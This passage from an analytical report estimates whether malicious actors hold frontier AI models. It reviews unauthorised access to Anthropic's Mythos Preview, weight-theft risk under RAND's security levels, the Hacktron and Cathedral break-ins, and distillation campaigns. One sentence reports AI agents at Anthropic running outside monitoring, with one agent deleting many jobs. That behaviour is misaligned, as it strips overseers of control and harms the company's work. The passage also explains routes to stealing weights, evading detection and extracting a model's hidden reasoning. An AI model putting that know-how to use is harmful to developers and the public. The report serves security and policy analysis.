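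Ending access also doesn't undo what a user has already done with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that by 21 April Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla knows its own code and may have started before the announcement, so an outsider would probably have found fewer. But a hostile user with two weeks of access could have kept a list of unknown flaws and exploited them even after Anthropic closed the account. Such a user could also have saved the model's answers to train another model.

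The last row of the table favours use, because someone with lasting access to a developer's systems may get each new model as it arrives. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) stated that the Discord group regularly used other unreleased Claude models. Tom's Hardware wrote only that the breach may have exposed several such models.

Claim C is therefore much easier to satisfy than claim B, which requires possession of a copy. If use with safeguards counts, claim C is close to certain. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5, the top-ranked model that June, to hundreds of millions of people. Some of them almost certainly meant serious harm, and a ban on users in China can't keep out everyone who hides their location. It is harder to tell whether a malicious actor has used such a model for dangerous work that its safeguards should have stopped.

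Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) gives some evidence that malicious actors were not using Mythos. It covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But the company could count only the misuse it detected, and it didn't know about the April intruders until someone told it. Opus 4.6 was the second-best released model in February 2026, so an attacker who used it that month may have had a top-three model through an ordinary account.

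### From amateurs to intelligence agencies

Daring Fireball, a technology blog, asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies lacked access if a group of enthusiasts had it. David Lindner had drawn the same conclusion about China. The argument is right about ability, because an intelligence agency has more skill, money and patience than a chat group, and the reported route required little of all three.

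But the group already had a contractor among its members. An agency would have needed its own contractor, or some other way in, during the few weeks when access mattered. Anthropic's admission about its vendors' screening makes it quite plausible that an agency got in, but doesn't show that one did.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the inference can go. Suppose that security at Anthropic's vendors is equally likely to be lax or tight. If it is lax, amateurs get in with a probability of 50% and a hostile state with 80%. If it is tight, the figures are 5% and 20%. Before any news, the probability that a state is in is 50%, the average of 80% and 20%. The news that amateurs got in makes lax security ten times as likely as tight security, or about 91% to 9%. The new probability is then

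P(state has use) = 0.91 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.20 ≈ 0.75

The news raises the probability that a hostile state got in, but leaves a one-in-four chance that none did. The calculation assumes that the amateurs' success is evidence about a state's chances only because it is evidence about the security. If the amateurs succeeded mainly because of one member's job, their success is weaker evidence of poor security in general, and the probability should rise by less.

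Persistent, large-scale use is harder to infer. The Discord group escaped notice while building websites, but an agency that used Mythos to search for vulnerabilities all day would send the kind of requests that Anthropic's monitoring looks for. It could send fewer requests or disguise them, but it would get less out of the model. Suppose a state manages persistent, large-scale use with a probability of 20% under lax security and 5% under tight security. The same news then raises the probability only from 12.5% to about 19%.

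Anthropic also closed this route within a day, so any state that depended on it would have lost access. Other routes may exist. Anthropic wrote that the gap in its biological filters made similar undiscovered problems more likely. Each new partner also adds people who could lose or sell a password. The Trump administration reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos Preview (Just Security, *Too Dangerous to Deploy*).

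Neither episode should much change anyone's estimate for claim B. The April intruders had a key that let them send requests to the model, but it didn't give them access to the stored weights. Amazon's researchers used Fable 5 as customers. A company that is careless with its vendors may be careless elsewhere, but to judge how safe the weights are, we need evidence about the systems that hold them.

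## Theft of model weights: what the 2026 security tests of OpenAI and Anthropic showed

A developer can't revoke access to a stolen copy of its weights the way it can close a customer's account. Claim B, that a malicious actor possesses a top-three model somebody else built, depends on how well a few companies protect their weights. Outsiders can't inspect those defences, but in the second half of 2026, two teams of researchers with permission to look for flaws broke into parts of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the press reported on security assessments of both companies.

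### RAND's five security levels

Such assessments usually use a scale from the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security officials and staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it can probably stop.

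| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more skilled hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

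Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them and logs who uses them. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, the company also guards against insiders by letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult and by requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive actions.

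SL5 is much harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at detailed requirements for it, describes attackers with a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from such attackers. It thought the necessary measures, such as isolated networks and special hardware to hold the weights, might take five years to develop and install.

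A security level is a judgement, because RAND did not set up a certification scheme and warned that rating a real company is difficult and sometimes controversial. "Can probably stop" also means that the defence could still fail, especially if an attacker tries many times.

### How the two companies rate

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. The press accounts don't identify the assessors.

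Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that they could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

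Anthropic's own account gives the rating some support. The company protects its weights to a standard it calls ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, explains that the standard aims to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop those attackers. The attackers ASL-3 aims to stop closely resemble RAND's list for SL3, and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders would explain a rating just below that level.

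The August report lists ten protections for the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, and hardware security keys. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, and rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. Those details would help an attacker, so the secrecy is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the protections work.

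OpenAI has said less about its security. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, summarised a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners in its offices, reduced the number of staff who could see sensitive projects and required approval for connections from its computers to the outside internet. These measures address some of the risks that separate SL2 from SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a security specialist similarly estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate.

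Both companies could improve their security, but this would slow down their work on improving models, and a company that accepts the delay may lose ground to competitors that don't. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports Rosen's view that a higher level of security would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. Rosen, who now directs research at an AI policy think tank, wants the government to help with classified threat assessments and security expertise.

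Anthropic has promised to complete "moonshot" security projects against the world's best-resourced attackers by the time its models can automate much of AI research. thezvi doubted that these projects and the company's other planned measures would be enough, and complained that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3" while the models improved.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. rud.is lists three reasons from the report:

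- The company keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies.
- Attackers get better AI tools faster than defenders improve their systems.
- Checks on customers and defences against copying a model through its answers make legitimate access less useful to a spy, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The reported ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon held third place in November, has far more experience defending itself against governments. But RAND names Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

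### Hacktron's test of OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code. They started from the company's public discussion forum and reached the code by taking over employees' accounts for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. They submitted a harmless proposed change to prove they had access. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that they then stopped, without studying or downloading the code, and that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

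The attack took less than 72 hours from the first discovery and required only a few hours of human work. The researchers used a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on hacking, which the company offers to vetted security professionals. Their attempts with the previous model, Opus 4.8, had failed. According to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, Anthropic released Opus 5 on the day of one of these attempts, and an agent running on the new model had a working attack within a few hours.

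Some reports, such as InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), misstate the cost of breaking into OpenAI as less than $3,000. TechRadar quotes the researchers as saying that this sum covered two months of research on several companies, including Slack, Zoom and Meta, so OpenAI's share must have been smaller. But the sum includes only what they paid to use the AI model, and two months' wages for three skilled people would cost far more.

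OpenAI thanked the researchers and paid them $6,500. InfoCity explains that this covered only the flaw in OpenAI's login system, because the forum software was formally outside the company's reward programme. That exclusion gives an intruder no reason to avoid the forum software.

Hacktron claimed access to code and staff accounts, but not to any weights. At SL3, an employee's account should not be enough to copy weights, so the test doesn't contradict the reported rating. It does suggest that a hostile group could have made useful early progress toward stealing weights. An attacker can learn from code how a company's systems fit together and how its models are built, and a malicious change that passed review might have given the group further access.

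The researchers were also hard to detect. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, they said they knew of only one company, Shopify, that had noticed their activity, even though they had sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' software. Other companies may have noticed without the researchers knowing. Hacktron also gains customers and publicity from a story in which a small team with an AI model defeats a famous company. Still, OpenAI quickly fixed the problem and paid the researchers, which makes it very likely that the main findings are true.

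### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

Three months later, Anthropic was the target. The Washington Post reported on 26 October that Cathedral, another security startup, had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral's staff first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

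According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Anthropic said the intruders had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It acknowledged that they had seen contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but said they had not reached source code or weights.

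The two companies disagree about how the test went. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. If that is true, Anthropic may not have known the full extent of the intrusion at first, which slightly weakens its assurance about the weights. But if Cathedral had reached the weights, it would have had strong commercial reasons to say so, and press accounts of its report mention no such claim.

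Cathedral sells offensive and defensive hacking services to the US government, so a dramatic break-in at Anthropic is excellent advertising for it. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded the company a few months before the test. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* reports that the company has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion and has contracts with at least three federal agencies.

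An unnamed senior official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, then "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind". The official wasn't a neutral observer either. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* points out that Anthropic had been in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The official's inference is reasonable for salary data and chat messages, but applying it to weights requires more evidence. The agents got in through sales and personnel tools, and nothing in the reports shows that these tools brought them close to the machines that store models.

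The stolen messages could still help a thief choose a target, since staff discussions of unreleased models may reveal which ones are worth stealing and who has access to them. RBC-Ukraine reports that a developer who resigned from Anthropic in September had criticised the company for discussing critical work on Slack.

Neither test should much change an estimate of how well the weights themselves are protected. Testers who have permission stop early, so their results are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. But the public hears mostly about tests that succeed. Cathedral's days of failed attempts against Anthropic's own software would probably not have made the news on their own, and nobody knows how many other teams have tried and failed.

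Spies can also avoid the network, and software tests would not reveal this sort of spying. In October the authorities arrested a Saudi citizen accused of bugging a meeting room in San Francisco that an OpenAI executive used, according to 24 Chasa. The charge is unproven, and its report doesn't link the man to a government.

### What the lack of known thefts proves

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. By 2024 RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which spread online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Both models are far less capable than those anyone can download today.

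The leaks also became known in the same way, because someone put the files on the open internet. An intelligence agency would keep its copy secret. How much the silence since then should reassure us depends on two probabilities. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that a theft took place during the past year. Let d be the probability that such a theft would have become public by now.

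Imagine 100 possible versions of the past year, with p at 10% and d at 50%. A theft takes place in ten of them and becomes public in five. We have heard of no theft, so we must be in one of the other 95, and five of those contain a secret theft. The probability of a theft is therefore 5 out of 95, or 5.3%. In general,

P(theft, given silence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The formula assumes that nobody would report a theft that hadn't happened. The table shows how the result depends on the two inputs.

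| Chance d that a theft would be public | Result if p = 10% | Result if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 25.5% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 28.9% |

A lack of public reports is strong evidence that no theft took place if thefts usually become public, but it barely changes the estimated probability of a theft if they rarely do.

For criminals, d is probably high. A gang that stole a frontier model would want to sell it, demand a ransom or use it in attacks that investigators could study, and each of these makes discovery more likely.

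A state's theft would become public only if somebody noticed it and the news got out. With a 40% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second, d is 20%. There are good reasons to put the chance of anybody noticing no higher than 40%. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. rud.is describes an incident in which AI agents at Anthropic ran outside the company's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs, which a careful thief would not do.

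A company that does notice an intruder may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or because investigators want to watch what the intruder does. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even Hacktron, which wanted people to know of its success, waited eight weeks to announce it.

Some factors raise d. Frontier weights are among the largest files a company owns, so an unauthorised copy is easier to spot than a stolen document. AI companies also employ many people who talk to journalists, and embarrassing disclosures came out steadily in 2026. For a state, 20% is a reasonable guess for d, but 5% or 40% would be hard to rule out.

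Only recent thefts matter for claim B, because a model stolen two years ago is no longer in the top three. They are also the hardest to rule out. If a model was stolen last month, there has been little time for the news to come out, so d might be only 5%. The absence of reports then lowers a 10% estimate only to 9.5%.

Most of the work is therefore in choosing p, and the security levels help only roughly. If a state made two serious attempts in a year and each had a 5% chance of success, independently of the other, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

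1 − (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 10%

Ten such attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one success. If the attempts all met the same strong defence, they would tend to fail together, and that chance would be lower. Ratings at or below SL3 mean the companies' defences aren't designed to stop a capable state, which makes 5% per attempt look low. But RAND also observes that states rarely carry out their most elaborate operations, and the public evidence doesn't show how many they have aimed at model weights.

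### What a thief still needs

A thief must first get the files out. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes, so a limit on outgoing data can make this difficult. Copying a two-terabyte model, or 16 trillion bits, takes about 44 hours at 100 million bits per second. At one million bits per second, it takes about 185 days, by which time several better models will have appeared. A compressed copy would transfer faster but might perform worse.

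The thief then needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer used to train it. A widely used AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 25 of them could hold the two-terabyte model. Four standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the calculations. A state agency or a rich criminal group could easily obtain that many. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a long task that used ten million tokens would cost under $50.

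That price is from 2024, and the largest current models may cost more to run. One set of servers would be enough to look for flaws in a few important programs, but an agency that wanted to run thousands of AI agents day and night would need many sets, which would be harder to hide.

A thief also can't use the weights without software that matches the model's architecture, which is the way its calculations are arranged. This is a modest barrier. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and an expert might even work it out from the structure of the stolen file. A company's code would probably reveal the architecture, so a weight thief could get it through access like Hacktron's. The thief would also have to replace the developer's tools for letting the model search, run programs and check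 its work, or do without them.

Time limits claim B the most. Suppose a model stays in the top three for ten weeks after its developer's staff begin to use it. A thief who finishes copying it in week five and has it running in week eight possesses a top-three model for five weeks but can use it for only two of them. A model kept for internal use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might keep its rank longer.

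This makes the probability that a malicious actor holds a top-three copy on any particular day much lower than the probability that one stole such a copy during the year. If the chance of a theft in a year is 10%, and the stolen model keeps its rank for two months, the chance on a given day is roughly

10% × 2/12 ≈ 1.7%

The calculation assumes a single theft, after which the thief loses access. A spy who stays inside the company's systems could copy each new model as it appears. The chance that a malicious actor holds one of the most capable models on a given day would then be close to the chance that such a spy is in place, and rapid progress would no longer protect the developer.

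## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns against US developers

A company that can't steal a model's weights can still copy some of the model's abilities by sending it a huge number of requests and training another model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale. Because the student is a new model with its own weights, these campaigns are relevant to claim A, that a malicious actor has built a top-three model itself, and claim D, that it has a model as good as the third-best of some months ago.

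### How distillation works

The copier needs a pretrained student to begin with. Distillation then shows the student how a better model applies general knowledge.

The first step is to collect prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One request like this looks ordinary, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The choice of prompts limits what the student model can learn, since a million programming questions will teach it little chemistry.

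Next, the copier gathers the teacher's answers, which are only text and don't include the teacher's weights or training data. The full reasoning that a model writes before its answer is valuable because it shows a method as well as a result, but developers often hide it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reasoning may differ from how Claude actually reached the answer, but it can still be a good worked example.

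The copier then filters the answers. For mathematics and code, a program can check which ones are right. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem in 40% of attempts, and the copier asks eight times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution is

1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 98%

The filtered collection can therefore be better than the teacher's usual output. No program can check business advice or an essay in this way, so more of the teacher's mistakes stay in the training data.

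In the training step, the copier adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable. For an answer made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, training reduces

loss = −Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The formula rewards resemblance, whether or not the answer is true. A student can therefore pick up a confident, expert style without the knowledge behind it. Researchers at Berkeley demonstrated this in 2023 with small models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

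Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The teacher model can still help by creating tasks or grading the attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. At this stage the student can find solutions the teacher never gave, but it has to make the attempts itself, which takes a lot of computing power.

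### How much a student learns

DeepSeek measured the effect under favourable conditions in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. One of these was a Qwen model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's size. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of the examples.

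| Test | R1, the teacher | Qwen after distillation | Qwen after reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The distilled model came much closer to R1 than the model trained without a teacher model. On MATH-500 alone, it would have looked nearly equal to R1, but it scored seven to nine points lower on the harder tests. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

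A second experiment from early 2025, called s1, needed far fewer examples. It trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after it. When trained instead on all 59,000 examples collected for the experiment, it solved 16. A thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics from scratch, so they probably taught Qwen to use mathematics it had already learned.

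Both experiments used small students and teachers whose reasoning was visible. A company that distils a model with hidden reasoning would probably gain less from each answer. A larger student might learn more, and neither experiment shows how much ability passes between two frontier-size models.

Short tests can also hide weaknesses that matter in tasks with many steps, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Suppose a teacher model gets 99% of steps right and its student 97%. If any mistake causes failure, they succeed 95% and 86% of the time on a five-step task, but 37% and 5% of the time on a 100-step task. The gap would usually be smaller in practice because real models can notice and correct some mistakes.

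### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* lists what those operators sought.

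| Accused | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of tools by AI agents |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies in the February case used resellers that run large networks of accounts, and that one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send.

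Anthropic said it had traced the February campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, using internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google described similar attempts on Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse, but it's unlikely that all three invented the same problem.

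The exact counts are less certain. Students, professors, software developers and hobbyists in China use the same resellers, according to Lawfare, and Anthropic acknowledges that resellers mix distillation with unrelated requests, so some of the 16 million exchanges may have come from ordinary customers. Anthropic could also have missed other campaigns. By September it had disrupted distillation by seven Chinese laboratories, according to ThePrint, which names Xiaomi as well as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

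The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned. If each of the 28.8 million answers contained 1,000 tokens, the Alibaba-linked operators would have collected about 29 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many. The answers could have improved a student considerably but couldn't have replaced its pretraining.

### The joint advisory and Kimi K3

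In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. The phrase "appear to match" doesn't establish how good the copies are.

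On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory in detail. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They accused Z.AI, for example, of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models.

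The agencies probably have intelligence they can't publish, and their advisory is more specific than Anthropic's post, but some of its details need careful reading. SecureWorld says the DeepSeek campaign fed the training of V3 and R1 and targeted models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either of those models existed, so their answers can only have gone into later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. The criticism is fair if the accusation is true, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no cost estimate of their own.

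The most important accusation for judging rank concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that K3, which Moonshot presented on 16 July, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On those tests, it ranked third among released models. Kratsios then said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable for K3, using a platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

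Moonshot had little time to distill Fable 5, because the June shutdown left customers only about 18 days with the model before K3 appeared. One pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May. Even if so, Moonshot could still have distilled Fable, because a developer can add distilled answers late in training. But Fable would then explain only the last improvements to K3, not most of its ability.

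K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers. K3's training data therefore probably contained text written by Claude. This doesn't show that the text came from Fable, or that Moonshot collected it through fraudulent accounts, since people publish a lot of Claude's writing on the internet. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of public evidence for the claims, some of whom credited K3's performance to Moonshot's own technical innovations.

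### The replies, and what counts as malicious

The accused companies have said almost nothing. TechInformed found no public response from the three named in February, Alibaba didn't answer Reuters about the June letter, and none of the six answered The Next Web in September. The silence could come from guilt or legal caution, so it is weak evidence of either.

Chinese officials have denied wrongdoing. After the first accusations, the embassy in Washington told reporters that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. In September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the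 Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian described distillation as a common way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that the technique is common. It objects to false accounts and broken terms of service, and Tian's reply doesn't address either.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, because American developers trained their models on other people's work without asking. Chen and Zhang mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over books. Fortune (2026) questioned where the line falls between theft and standard industry practice. The objection weakens Anthropic's moral case considerably, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place or how much the student models learned from them.

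The law is unsettled too. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a claim. US export controls don't cover distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic wants Congress to change this, and it has a commercial interest in the change because investors considering its planned share sale will ask how easily rivals can copy its models.

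Commercial copying isn't malicious use in itself. A company that distils Claude to sell a cheaper coding assistant may break a contract, and perhaps a law, but it doesn't intend serious harm to others in the sense used here. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies could pass distilled abilities on to the military and intelligence services. That is possible, but the public accusations document only the copying. The advisory says that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered them. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba is challenging that decision in court.

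### Can a student reach the top three?

A copier can only learn from a model that answers its requests, so distillation is more useful for following the leading developers than for overtaking them. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic's letter linked the campaign to the abilities of Mythos Preview, but only selected organisations had access to that model, and Fable 5 went on sale four days after the campaign ended. So the operators were almost certainly querying weaker models, such as Opus 4.7.

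How far behind a copier would end up depends on the length of the campaign and on how much ability gets lost. If three developers each had an internal model three points better than their released one, a newcomer in September 2026 needed an ECI score of about 166 to be third overall. The best released model also scored 166, so a perfect copy of it, finished in an instant, would tie for third. Suppose the copying took five weeks, roughly the time between the releases of Fable 5 and K3. At 15 points a year, third place would have moved up by

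15 × 5/52 ≈ 1.4 points

The student would then have to score 1.4 points higher than its teacher to rank third, after making up whatever it had lost in copying. This gap is small, and the copier can narrow it by reacting quickly to new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A student can also become better than its teacher. Filtering removes many of the teacher's mistakes, and reinforcement learning can find better solutions than the teacher's. A student can also learn from several teachers. Suppose one model scores 90 on coding and 70 on mathematics, and another scores the reverse, so both average 80. A student that learned each subject from the better teacher and scored 85 in both would have a higher average than either teacher, though it would lead in neither subject. The advisory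 lists models from four American developers, which suggests that some companies are trying to combine teachers in a similar way.

But the leading developers can do all of this too, and they can distil from their own internal models, with the full reasoning and no risk of losing access. To overtake them, a copier would need better methods or more computing power for the later stages of training. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand. If so, the government's own explanation of K3 involves a great deal of computing power as well as distillation.

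K3 came closer to the top three than we would expect from this argument, but its third place held only on some tests and only among released models. Anthropic already had Model 2 by then, which was better than Mythos 5 and so probably better than K3. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro was 14 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. We would expect a distilled model to do well on popular benchmarks and less well elsewhere, but a developer can produce the same pattern without distillation by training for the tests.

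Someone with a contractor's access, like the people who got into Mythos Preview in April, could also save an internal model's answers and train another model on them. The s1 experiment suggests that even 1,000 good answers might help in a narrow field, and a collection that small would be easy to hide. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this with an internal model.

Developers can also secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning, as the joint advisory recommends. A copier might then waste months working with poor data. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and would have no way to find out.

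Safeguards only partly prevent a copier from acquiring the most dangerous skills. Fable refuses many hacking requests, so a copier can't collect good answers to them, but it can still collect ordinary programming answers and train the student model in hacking separately. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. A criminal group would find distillation difficult, since it would need a strong student model, chips and people who know how to train models. Waiting for a company to do the work and publish the result would be much easier. Moonshot announced that it would release K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after it presented the model, and anyone who downloads them gets whatever K3 learned from Claude without sending Claude a request.

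## Models anyone can download: GLM-5.3 and the measured lag

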